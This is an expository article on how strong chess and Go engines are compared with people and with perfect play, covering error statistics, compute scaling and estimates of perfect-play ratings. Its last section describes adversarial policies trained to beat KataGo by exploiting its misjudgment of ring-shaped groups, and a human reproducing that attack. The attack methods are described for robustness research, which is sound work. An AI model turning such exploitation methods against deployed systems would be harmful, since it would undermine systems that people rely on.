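| Viswanathan Anand | 88 | 0.40 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 56 | 0.41 |
| Garry Kasparov | 197 | 0.52 |
| Mikhail Tal | 42 | 1.11 |
| Max Euwe | 63 | 1.13 |
| Wilhelm Steinitz | 115 | 1.30 |

These figures come from world championship games. In a larger set of elite games, Carlsen lost 0.66 points per game, Kasparov 0.71 and Fischer 0.75. Ismail also calculated a score that takes results into account, and the three were level on that measure. He infers that Fischer's moves, though less accurate, led opponents to make more mistakes.

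A level game is worth half a point to each side. If Carlsen lost 0.41 points through errors against an opponent who lost none, he would score 0.09, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 400 points. The same calculation would give Kasparov a negative score, so it can't be quite right. A player can lose more than half a point in a game only if the opponent also makes errors, which inflates the totals in human games. But an engine would set harder problems than any human opponent, so a human might make more errors against it.

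Ismail's figures for engines also show that when the grading engines are weaker than the player, they can score its moves as better than perfect. The best version of Stockfish in his data lost minus 0.29 points per game.

### A few moves that matter

An average can hide how unevenly errors are spread. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured this with games between two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to about 1500 Elo. A full-strength Stockfish could replace a limited number of White's moves. Each score is an average over a million games.

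| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One move, when the immediate gain is large enough | 0.656 |
| One move, after weighing the gain against waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, after weighing the gain against waiting | 0.822 |
| Four moves, when the immediate gain is large enough | 0.907 |

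One move from a strong engine at a well-chosen moment is worth more than five at random moments. By the rating formula, one such move raises White's strength by about 140 points, and two raise it by about 255. The engine also tracks the whole game and identifies when help is worth most, which a person playing alone cannot do.

People would gain less from one engine move than the weakened engines did. Keren compared the engine games with Lichess games between people of similar rating and found that people are worse at winning from good positions. He estimates that a person with one engine move would score about 0.63. So at 1500 Elo, much of the gap to a strong engine comes from a few large mistakes. World champions make such mistakes much less often, and the experiment did not test how much one engine move would help them.

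### Exact grades for simple positions

Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to grade moves exactly in two collections of games. One held about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and the other about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They kept positions with six pieces or fewer in which the player to move could still force at least a draw, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by strong players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

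Anderson and colleagues measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player choosing at random would err at exactly that rate. Real players behave roughly as if they were a fixed number of times more likely to choose any given safe move than any given blunder, about 15 times for the amateurs and 100 times for the strong players. When half the moves are blunders, this rule predicts an error rate of 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for strong players. When 90 percent are blunders, the predicted rates rise to 38 and 8 percent.

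The difficulty of a position affected error rates more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 made more errors at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

The researchers then trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and correct moves. Its predictions were 75 percent accurate using only the difficulty of the position, 55 percent using only the players' ratings, and 53 percent using only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve accuracy. When all the decisions came from the same position, however, predictions based on the player's rating were 62 percent accurate, so skill still matters when difficulty is held constant.

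Chess players found this kind of prediction difficult. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and guessed which position White had blundered in. They were right 69 percent of the time, and the program was right 79 percent of the time on the same kind of question.

In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in each example, and the worst possible result was a draw, so the stronger players could not have been taking a risk for a later advantage. Anderson and colleagues don't explain the effect. It shows that stronger players don't play better in every position, but the data come from amateurs in three-minute games, so they don't show that grandmasters have similar blind spots.

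The difficulty of positions also helps explain the odds matches. Anderson and colleagues suggested studying whether strong players steer their opponents towards positions with a high blunder potential. Leela's odds networks learned to do something like this.

### Time and intuition

In the amateur games that Anderson and colleagues studied, extra time on the clock beyond about ten seconds made little difference to how often players blundered. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, probably because they did not know what to do.

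The same pattern appears in slow professional games. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) used Stockfish 14 to grade more than 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500, who had two hours or more per game. Players took longer when there were more moves to consider or when the best two were close in quality, and faster decisions were better on average. Once the researchers accounted for decision time, players who were short of time played worse.

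This suggests that professionals recognise the right move quickly in many positions, and that long thought is a sign that they haven't recognised it. It doesn't mean that they would play better if they hurried. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, tested human intuition against an engine restricted to about human strength, using a much stronger engine to grade the moves of both.

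The professionals often played differently from the restricted engine. They did worse than it when they were ahead and better when they were behind. They deviated from it more in complex positions, but their moves there were not systematically worse. So a person and an engine of equal strength can have different skills, and people use experience to make up for part of what they lack in calculation.

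### What players learned from engines

Grading can also show whether people improve once they can learn from engines. In Go, play can be compared before and after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses a superhuman engine as the standard, so improvement appears as a smaller gap between human and engine moves. Players seem to have benefited from seeing the engine's reasoning, but perhaps not much from seeing its moves alone. This makes sense, because a professional who copies a strange move without knowing the continuation can easily go wrong two moves later.

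Later work also found that human play improved. Keren cites a large analysis that compared professional Go players' moves with the alternatives an engine would have considered. After superhuman engines appeared, players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found the greatest improvement among younger players and in the opening, which is the part of the game that players can most easily prepare at home.

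The newest data concern style more than accuracy. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point on the board, then added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. They linked groups of stones and disputed areas that changed together, with stronger links between those close to each other. They call a position high-tension when its links are strong enough for one move to affect several parts of the board.

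Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues think people learned to play more like engines and stopped simplifying positions too early. AlphaGo can explain the peak but not the start of the rise, because the best Go programs still needed handicap stones to beat professionals then.

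Tension was highest among beginners, who crowd their stones together and fight over everything, and it fell steadily as rank rose, so high tension doesn't indicate strength either. Grading moves is more informative about the gap between humans and engines. Human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middle game as unsettled fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now enter more complex positions than they used to, but they still play them less well than engines do.

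### Knowledge or calculation

Engines may be ahead because they use knowledge that people could learn, or because they calculate and evaluate in ways people cannot copy. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested the first possibility in chess with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They searched its neural network for concepts that did not appear in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

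Four grandmasters first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better at the end than at the beginning, so humans can learn some of the concepts engines use. But with only four people, practice or easier puzzles could account for part of the improvement. Players also know that a puzzle has something to find, which they don't know in a game. The experiment did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

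The gap of 400 to 1,200 points between Stockfish and Carlsen is what remains after top players have studied for about twenty years with engines stronger than themselves, while the engines also improved. One rough measure of how much players gained from a better engine is the recent rise in draws, which is equivalent to about 144 rating points for players rated 2000. Even if engines caused the whole rise and top players gained as much, the gain would be much smaller than the remaining gap.

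Barthelemy's work suggests one reason the rest is hard to learn. An engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will play the best moves, so memorising that a position is good for White does not help much if White cannot find those moves. Barthelemy measured how many choices a player must get right along the engine's main line, over eight half-moves, in 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In his model, the lines are hardest for experts when the position is nearly level, and about 64 percent of the positions were within one pawn of equality. If a line contains the equivalent of four 50-50 choices, a player has one chance in 16 of following it to the end.

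At least in Go, the engines' advantage probably comes from more than calculation. Morse thought that KataGo's edge over Shin lay in judging positions. That judgement comes from a neural network trained on a very large number of games, and nobody can turn it into rules for a person to learn. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in style to the limits of human working memory, but they did not test that explanation. They also found that KataGo kept slightly more tension on the board than professionals even with only about 100 simulated continuations per move, a tiny search for KataGo. This suggests that part of its advantage is in the network itself, before any deep search.

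## Engines against engines, and the distance to perfect play

People can no longer play well enough to expose most of an engine's errors, but another engine can, and so can a copy of the same engine with more time. Games between engines therefore show how much strength extra computing still adds. Hobbyists and researchers have also used them to estimate the rating of a player that never makes a mistake.

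### What a doubling of time buys

Ed Schröder, the programmer of Rebel Century, had eleven engines play copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. Rebel's *time odds matches* (2021) gives the rating points gained over four doublings, from one second a move to sixteen. This table includes six of the engines.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws, 8 against 16 |
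|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Stronger engines gain less from a doubling, and most engines gain less from each further doubling. Chance can move a single entry by ten points or more, which is probably why Stockfish 14's gain falls to 15 and then rises to 24.

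In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a blogger repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move. After twelve halvings, from 17.5 million positions to about 4,300, its rating had fallen from 3302 to 1903. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The rule of thumb that chess programmers used to quote, 70 points per doubling, holds only in the middle of the range. The blogger found that it failed above about a million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and above about four million for the older engine Houdini 3.

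Draws account for much of the shrinkage in the rating gain from extra time. Two copies of Fruit, one with two seconds a move and the other with one, drew 39 percent of their games, and the copy with more time won about 3.6 games for each one it lost. Stockfish 14 drew 84 percent of its games under the same conditions, but the copy with more time won 5.2 for each loss. Measured by the ratio of wins to losses, extra time helped Stockfish more than Fruit, although Stockfish's rating gain was less than a third as large. Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that top chess engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. He guessed that they would gain more in a chess variant with no draws or a longer board.

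### Hardware and software

Engines have improved because computers got faster and programs got better. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which covered chess, Go and other areas of computing, estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by the blogger who slowed down Stockfish 8, found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play at the same level. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software accounts for a little over 60 percent of the progress.

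The blogger also measured the split in rating points. Eight times the computing gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, or 30 percent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play mainly one another. These figures don't fit the factor of 32 well, because the last two doublings would have to close the remaining 190 to 442 points. They would then be worth more than the first three, when they should be worth less. All the games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less. At most, the experiment supports a roughly even split, with software somewhat ahead.

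Software has kept advancing since then. According to the Stockfish developers, version 17 analyses a game at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. In the test behind this figure, reported on the project's *Useful data* page, version 17 with ten seconds a game played level with version 14 with 60 seconds. For one-minute games, the page gives a factor of 16. This appears to be extrapolated, because version 14 had at most eight times as much time in the listed matches, and version 17 was still ahead.

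Much of this advance comes from ignoring more moves. From the starting position, Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, while Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million. The comparison overstates the newer version's improvement, because Stockfish 17 skips more branches at the same nominal depth.

Developing better software also takes hardware. The project accepts or rejects each change by playing thousands of test games, and while developing version 11 it had up to 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute. The networks in later versions learned from hundreds of billions of positions. A programmer with the same ideas in 1997 would not have had the computing power to tune them.

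With that reservation, the blogger's experiment suggests that Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 PC, about nine years before programs on home computers reached that level.

The Stockfish developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on a four-core processor, could play level with the human champion at time odds of 1:1000. The engine would have about five seconds for the whole game, and the champion would have normal classical time. They did not test this against a champion. Results for Stockfish 8 suggest that the estimate was cautious. In a thousandth of classical time, a four-core machine can search about 1.3 million positions a move, and at that number Stockfish 8 still rated about 3200. It dropped to 2800 only at 68,000 positions a move, or odds of about 1:19,000. However, those ratings come from an engine list and may be too high for play against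 people, which could explain part of the difference.

### Programs that train themselves

Programs like AlphaZero use computing power to train a neural network through games against itself, and then to search for moves during play. Researchers have measured how playing strength depends on the amount of computing used in training, using games small enough that they could train many networks from scratch.

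The mathematics is simple if each player has a playing strength γ, such that A's expected score against B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant. Suppose that strength grows as a power of the computing used, C:

γ ∝ C^a, so each doubling of C adds 400 × a × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 × a rating points

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found this pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players line up marbles on a board with rotating quarters. Ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation when the network was the best size for that amount of computation, and with the logarithm of network size when training was unlimited. The exponents were similar in the two games, even though the games differ in length and number of available moves.

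*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which measured Hex programs against perfect play, found the same relation earlier. According to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the gain per doubling was the same on every board size, and a predictable amount of extra search could make up for less training.

Fruit's gain of 120 points per doubling corresponds to an exponent of about one, and Stockfish 14's gain from its last doubling corresponds to an exponent of 0.2. Chess engines therefore no longer follow the straight line that the self-trained programs followed. Any such line has to bend eventually, because no program can play better than perfectly. Where it bends depends on the game, so we cannot use the slope measured in Connect Four or Hex to find the limit in chess or Go.

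### Why chess has a highest rating

Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote in the nineteenth century that experts agreed a game should end in a draw if both sides play properly. If they were right, nobody can beat a player who makes no errors, and ratings have an upper limit.

The limit follows from the rating formula. Let e be the lowest score a player can expect against any opponent at all. Then

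opponent's rating lead ≤ 400 × log₁₀((1 − e) / e)

The right-hand side is finite whenever e is above zero, which is true even for a program that picks legal moves at random. If each position has about 35 legal moves, at least one of which keeps the draw, and a game lasts 40 moves, the program plays a whole game without error about once in 10⁶² games. Perfect play is then at most about 24,800 points above it. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which always keeps the draw, plays without error about once in 10¹⁹ games, so perfect play is at most about 7,750 points above that player. This player is surely weaker than Carlsen at his peak of 2882, so perfect play would be rated below about 10,600.

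These limits are very loose, and they get looser if the games are longer. Games between computers average about 64 moves, which raises the second limit to about 15,200. A useful limit has to start from a strong player.

In 2012 Regan estimated an upper limit for the rating of perfect play, using Kramnik, who was then rated about 2800. If a player of that strength can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, he scores 1 percent, so no opponent can be more than about 800 points ahead, and perfect play is rated below 3600. The weak point is the draw rate, which nobody has tested. If Stockfish is 1,000 points above Carlsen, as some rating lists suggest, he would draw only about one game in 160 against it, and perhaps fewer against a perfect player. Conversely, if a 2800 player really could draw one game in fifty against anybody, Stockfish's lead could not be in the upper part of its estimated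 range of 400 to 1,200 points.

Regan later based his estimate on engines instead. In his seminar notes for the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25 percent against every possible opponent, which means no opponent can be rated more than about 190 points above it. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class on ordinary computers with two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, perfect play cannot be rated higher than the 3800s.

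Regan adds the condition that the engine must vary its moves a little at random. Otherwise, an opponent who knew exactly how it would reply could look for a line in which it goes wrong and play that line every time. The bound has to hold against such an opponent too, so a high draw rate in ordinary matches is not enough to establish it.

### Estimates of the highest rating

Other estimates extend a trend until it reaches perfection, and they disagree by thousands of points.

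One way to estimate the rating of perfect play is to find where every game would be a draw. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the draw rates of people and engines at different ratings, and the line reached 100 percent at about 5237. A reader who commented on Friedel (2026), *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, had used draw rates around 2010, looking at how they rise with ratings and longer time controls, and got about 3800, which he would now lower to 3700. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum member called Laskos guessed that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, the engine Komodo would gain nothing from having twice the time of an identical copy, because every game would be a draw. Draw rates need not follow a straight line, and they also depend on the openings and the time control.

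A second approach extrapolates from search depth. In 2013 Ferreira played 24,000 games between copies of Houdini searching 6 to 20 half-moves ahead, and each extra half-move was worth about 66 points. The deepest copy had a rating of about 2,894. Extending this trend to 80 half-moves, the length of a 40-move game, gives a rating of 6,872. This estimate assumes that every half-move is worth as much as the last, which contradicts all the experiments in which engines get more time. It also depends mostly on how far the trend is extended. At 128 half-moves, the length of an average game between computers, the rating would be above 10,000.

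Regan estimated the rating of perfect play by extrapolating from the quality of moves. Higher-rated players choose the engine's top-ranked move more often and have a lower average error. Extending the first trend to complete agreement with the engine gives a rating above 5000, but strong engines agree with one another only about 75 percent of the time, and extending the trend to that rate gives 3500 to 4000. Extending the second trend to an average error of zero gives 3193 for classical games from the second half of 2024, and barely 3500 with a curved fit to games from January 2025. Online blitz gives over 4600, which Regan reduces to about 3800 to allow for the faster games and the website's higher ratings.

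He doesn't trust any of these figures. The engine that graded the moves ran in a fast mode with a rating of about 3100 to 3200, and above 3100 his method can't separate skill from noise.

Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, puts the rating limit at 4000. He argues that an engine that calculates deeply enough can always reach a draw, so no opponent can gain a rating lead over it. This is a good argument that a limit exists, but the figure of 4000 doesn't follow from it and is his own judgement.

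| Basis of the estimate | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Zero average error in classical games (Regan) | 3193 to 3500 |
| A 2800 player draws one game in fifty (Regan) | below 3600 |
| Draw rates, by a reader of Friedel's article | 3700 to 3800 |
| Stockfish 17 scores 25 percent against anyone (Regan) | at most the 3800s |
| Friedel's judgement | 4000 |
| Straight line through draw rates (Rutman) | 5,237 |
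| 66 points for each half-move of depth | 6,872 |
| Random choice among three sensible moves | at most 10,600 |
| Random legal moves | at most about 25,300 |

The lower estimates of the rating of perfect play assume that some quantity levels off, while the higher ones either assume no levelling off or use hardly any information about chess. The evidence on doubling supports levelling off. The estimates below 4000 are not all on the same scale, since some rating lists already put Stockfish above 4000.

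A better method would not give a single rating for perfect play either, because some perfect players are harder to play against than others. A perfect player that chose at random among the moves that keep the draw would probably draw most of its games against anyone strong. Its rating would then be about level with the top engines if it played only them, but only a little above 2700 if it played only grandmasters. A program that used Stockfish to choose among the same moves would beat the grandmasters by a wide margin.

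The opponent that scores best against Stockfish might not play perfectly. It could win with an unsound move if it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation.

### Draws, and why engines still improve

Draws are the main evidence that chess engines are close to perfect play. From the normal starting position or any balanced opening, two engines of similar strength now draw almost every game, especially in slower games. Draws have also become more common in human chess. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 75 percent of the games in Steinitz's 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 percent of the classical games in Carlsen's five title matches.

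In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points and that the article's author won a strong event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Today almost all top-level correspondence games are draws. The late grandmaster Dronov proposed shortening the time limit, which was 50 days for ten moves, to bring back some decisive games.

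TCEC avoids this by choosing the openings. Its final has 100 games, with each engine playing both sides of 50 openings. Chessdom lists the results of the finals that Stockfish won, including these six.

| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish won | Drawn | Stockfish lost | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | April 2018 | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54½ |
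| 21 | August 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57½ |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Draws have fallen by more than half since 2018, even though the engines have improved a great deal. Openings that favour one side make this possible, but they also mean that a loss can result from the starting position rather than a blunder. Stockfish may have started many of its 23 lost games in season 29 in a lost position. Seasons 11 and 29 ended with identical scores, which convert to a lead of 63 rating points, but Stockfish lost 2 games in season 11 and 23 in season 29.

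Game pairs reveal errors more reliably than single games, since a perfect player never loses a pair. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a pair in which White won both games, which does not show that either engine made an error. But Leela won five of the 50 pairs, so Stockfish made at least five errors that changed a result, despite running on some of the most powerful hardware available to any engine. Stockfish won more pairs than Leela, one of them partly because Leela lost a drawn position on time.

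Each new version of Stockfish beats the previous one by about as much as ever. Version 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many pairs as it lost. Version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18.

These gains are compatible with the draws, as the developers' matches between versions 14 and 17 show. The developers ran the matches at two time controls and with two sets of openings, one of ordinary three-move openings and the other of openings chosen to favour one side.

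| Openings | Seconds per side | Rating gap | Pairs version 17 won | Pairs tied | Pairs version 17 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 108 | 19,151 | 16,073 | 616 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 72 | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 |
| Unbalanced | 10 | 165 | 28,889 | 6,509 | 442 |
| Unbalanced | 60 | 164 | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 |

With ordinary openings, version 17's rating lead shrank by a third when both sides had more time, because the older version could then draw most positions. Yet version 17 was more clearly the better player in the slower games, winning 103 game pairs for each one it lost, compared with 31 in the fast games. In unbalanced openings, which start closer to the border between a win and a draw, its lead barely changed.

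From the normal starting position, perfect play may therefore be only a few dozen rating points above today's engines at slow time controls. Those engines may still make many errors in positions that are hard to judge. Engines now improve mostly in such positions, which people rarely reach with any chance of holding.

A high draw rate could also mislead if both engines misjudge the same positions, since neither would then exploit the other's mistakes. This risk is greater because Stockfish's recent networks learned from Leela's evaluations. The draws are strong evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play, but weaker evidence that the engines evaluate positions correctly.

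### Checking engines against exact answers

Play can be tested directly against perfection only in positions whose exact result has been worked out, which in chess are endgames. The Stockfish developers found that looking up positions with six pieces or fewer in a tablebase gained the engine about 16 rating points for versions 8 to 11, about 7 for version 12 and 2.7 for version 15. Exact knowledge of simple endgames hardly affects its results any more. But researchers at the University of Alberta found that some endgames with only five pieces were far beyond Leela's strongest network at the time, even with a deep search.

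Engines can be further from perfect play than they seem. The best programs for the board game awari, Marvin and Softwari, were thought to be nearly perfect until John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game in 2002. They turned out to have chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

In Go, researchers have solved only tiny boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists earlier solutions of the 5×5 board and of most boards with up to 30 intersections, while a full board has 361. In *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, a blogger compared a strong KataGo network with an optimal game on 5×5. KataGo mostly agreed with the solution, and its worst mistake was to rate another move 1.5 points better than the correct one.

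Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the engine on full-sized boards with endgame puzzles in which nearly all of the territory is safe and several small areas remain open. Because those areas don't affect one another, an exact solver can analyse each separately and combine the results. The researchers started with 22 difficult puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play, so one small mistake by White loses the game. They also made an altered version of each puzzle and collected easier positions from games in which the solver played perfectly.

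| Positions | Number | Correct moves, network alone | Correct moves with a search of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Altered puzzles | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94% | 98% |

The figures are for a strong KataGo network. Without search, a much weaker network found 40 percent of the correct moves in the original puzzles. KataGo then played against the exact solver from the positions in the last row, searching 500 positions a move, and kept the win in 90.8 percent of them.

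More search did not solve the hard puzzles. The weak network improved steadily up to 102,400 positions per move, but the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one puzzle where White has a single winning move, KataGo spent nearly all its search on a losing move after about 25,600 positions and never identified the winning one. In another, it found a winning move in a short search but abandoned it in a longer search because it rated the winning and losing moves about equally highly.

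KataGo typically erred in long corridors, narrow strips of open points where several moves have almost the same value. It often captured stones immediately, for slightly less than the best move was worth. It learns mainly to win, and in ordinary games a fraction of a point in one corridor seldom matters. The puzzles come from a book about the mathematics of Go endgames and were composed to make that fraction matter, so these error rates are weak evidence about KataGo's play in normal games. They do show that a superhuman engine can miss the exact answer in positions that a computer can solve by a known method.

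There are only guesses for whole games. A member of a Go forum suggested in *Strength as error distribution* that the best programs lose about ten points a game to perfect play, or roughly a tenth of a point per move. Another member thought that estimate was too low and said any such figure depends on thinking time, since programs get stronger with more of it.

In his two wins against KataGo, Shin lost a net 14 and 7 points from a lead of about 18.5. If KataGo also lost ten points in each game, as guessed above, Shin's own errors came to about 24 and 17 points. An opponent who made no errors would then have won the first game by about five points and lost the second by one or two. This suggests that two stones would be close to a fair handicap for the best human player against errorless play, provided that the opponent did nothing special to provoke mistakes.

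## Positions where strong engines play worse than people

A rating averages over the positions that a player's games reach, so an engine can hold a large lead and still misjudge some kinds of position badly if its opponents rarely steer the game there. Suppose an engine scores 99 percent against a champion, and a fault then turns one game in a thousand into a certain loss. The score falls to 98.9 percent, and the rating formula cuts the engine's lead from about 798 points to about 782. An opponent who could deliberately reach the position that triggers the fault would win every game.

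Rating lists reveal such weaknesses in engines only by accident, because ordinary opponents don't look for them. In Go, researchers trained a program to search for them.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against fixed versions of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

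The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It exploited a scoring rule from KataGo's training, under which hopeless stones count unless a player captures them. KataGo passed while such stones stood inside its territory, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with that territory uncounted. Under the rules people usually play, the two sides would have removed the stones and KataGo would have won. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that could not pass while a move could still matter.

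They trained a second adversary against this patched version, using about 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo's own training.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

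Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at every practical amount of search.

The second adversary exploits KataGo's errors in judging whether a group of stones can be captured. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it, and a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe, and its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate collapses shortly before the capture, often only one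 move before.

Under the rating formula, the adversary's 97.3 percent score puts it about 620 points above KataGo. But amateurs easily beat the adversary, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single list of ratings can fit all of these results. The adversary's wins also show how far KataGo is from perfect play in the strict sense. Regan's "top-class" strategy can expect to score at least 25 percent against any opponent, while KataGo, searching 4,096 positions a move, scored under 5 percent against the adversary.

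### A person using the same method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. In the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek says Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which antti's table values at more than 120 points. Shin Jinseo, a far better player than Pelrine, receives two handicap stones when playing KataGo.

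People have since used the attack against other engines, including Tencent's FineArt. David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote in the forum discussion that he had tested several engines in 2020 or 2021, after players first noticed the weakness, and that all of them misjudged the same positions. He edited positions a little at a time and checked KataGo's forecast of who would end up owning each point. The large error appeared only when an edit connected a group into a ring.

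Wu explains the error in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players usually judge whether an eye will hold by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. In the two-headed dragon, for example, two eyes that look false keep the group alive. Such loops are so rare in KataGo's training games that its network applies the ordinary pattern to them. People also make this mistake at first, but they usually learn the exception after a few examples.

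### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which was to start some training games from positions in which the attack was under way. They began with 0.08 percent of games in December 2022 and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. When Tseng and colleagues resumed its training against the new networks, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

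For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a vision transformer, in which any point can draw directly on any other, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. The transformer played at about the level of top professionals when it searched 32,768 positions a move.

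In the table, the first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended network | Positions searched per move | Won by a new or retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
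| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on, but a new attack then broke it. The new attackers also needed much less training compute than the defender. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent as much, and the last attacker in the series used 26 percent. But the drop from 81 to 4 percent shows that the nine rounds made one kind of attack almost useless against a deeper search.

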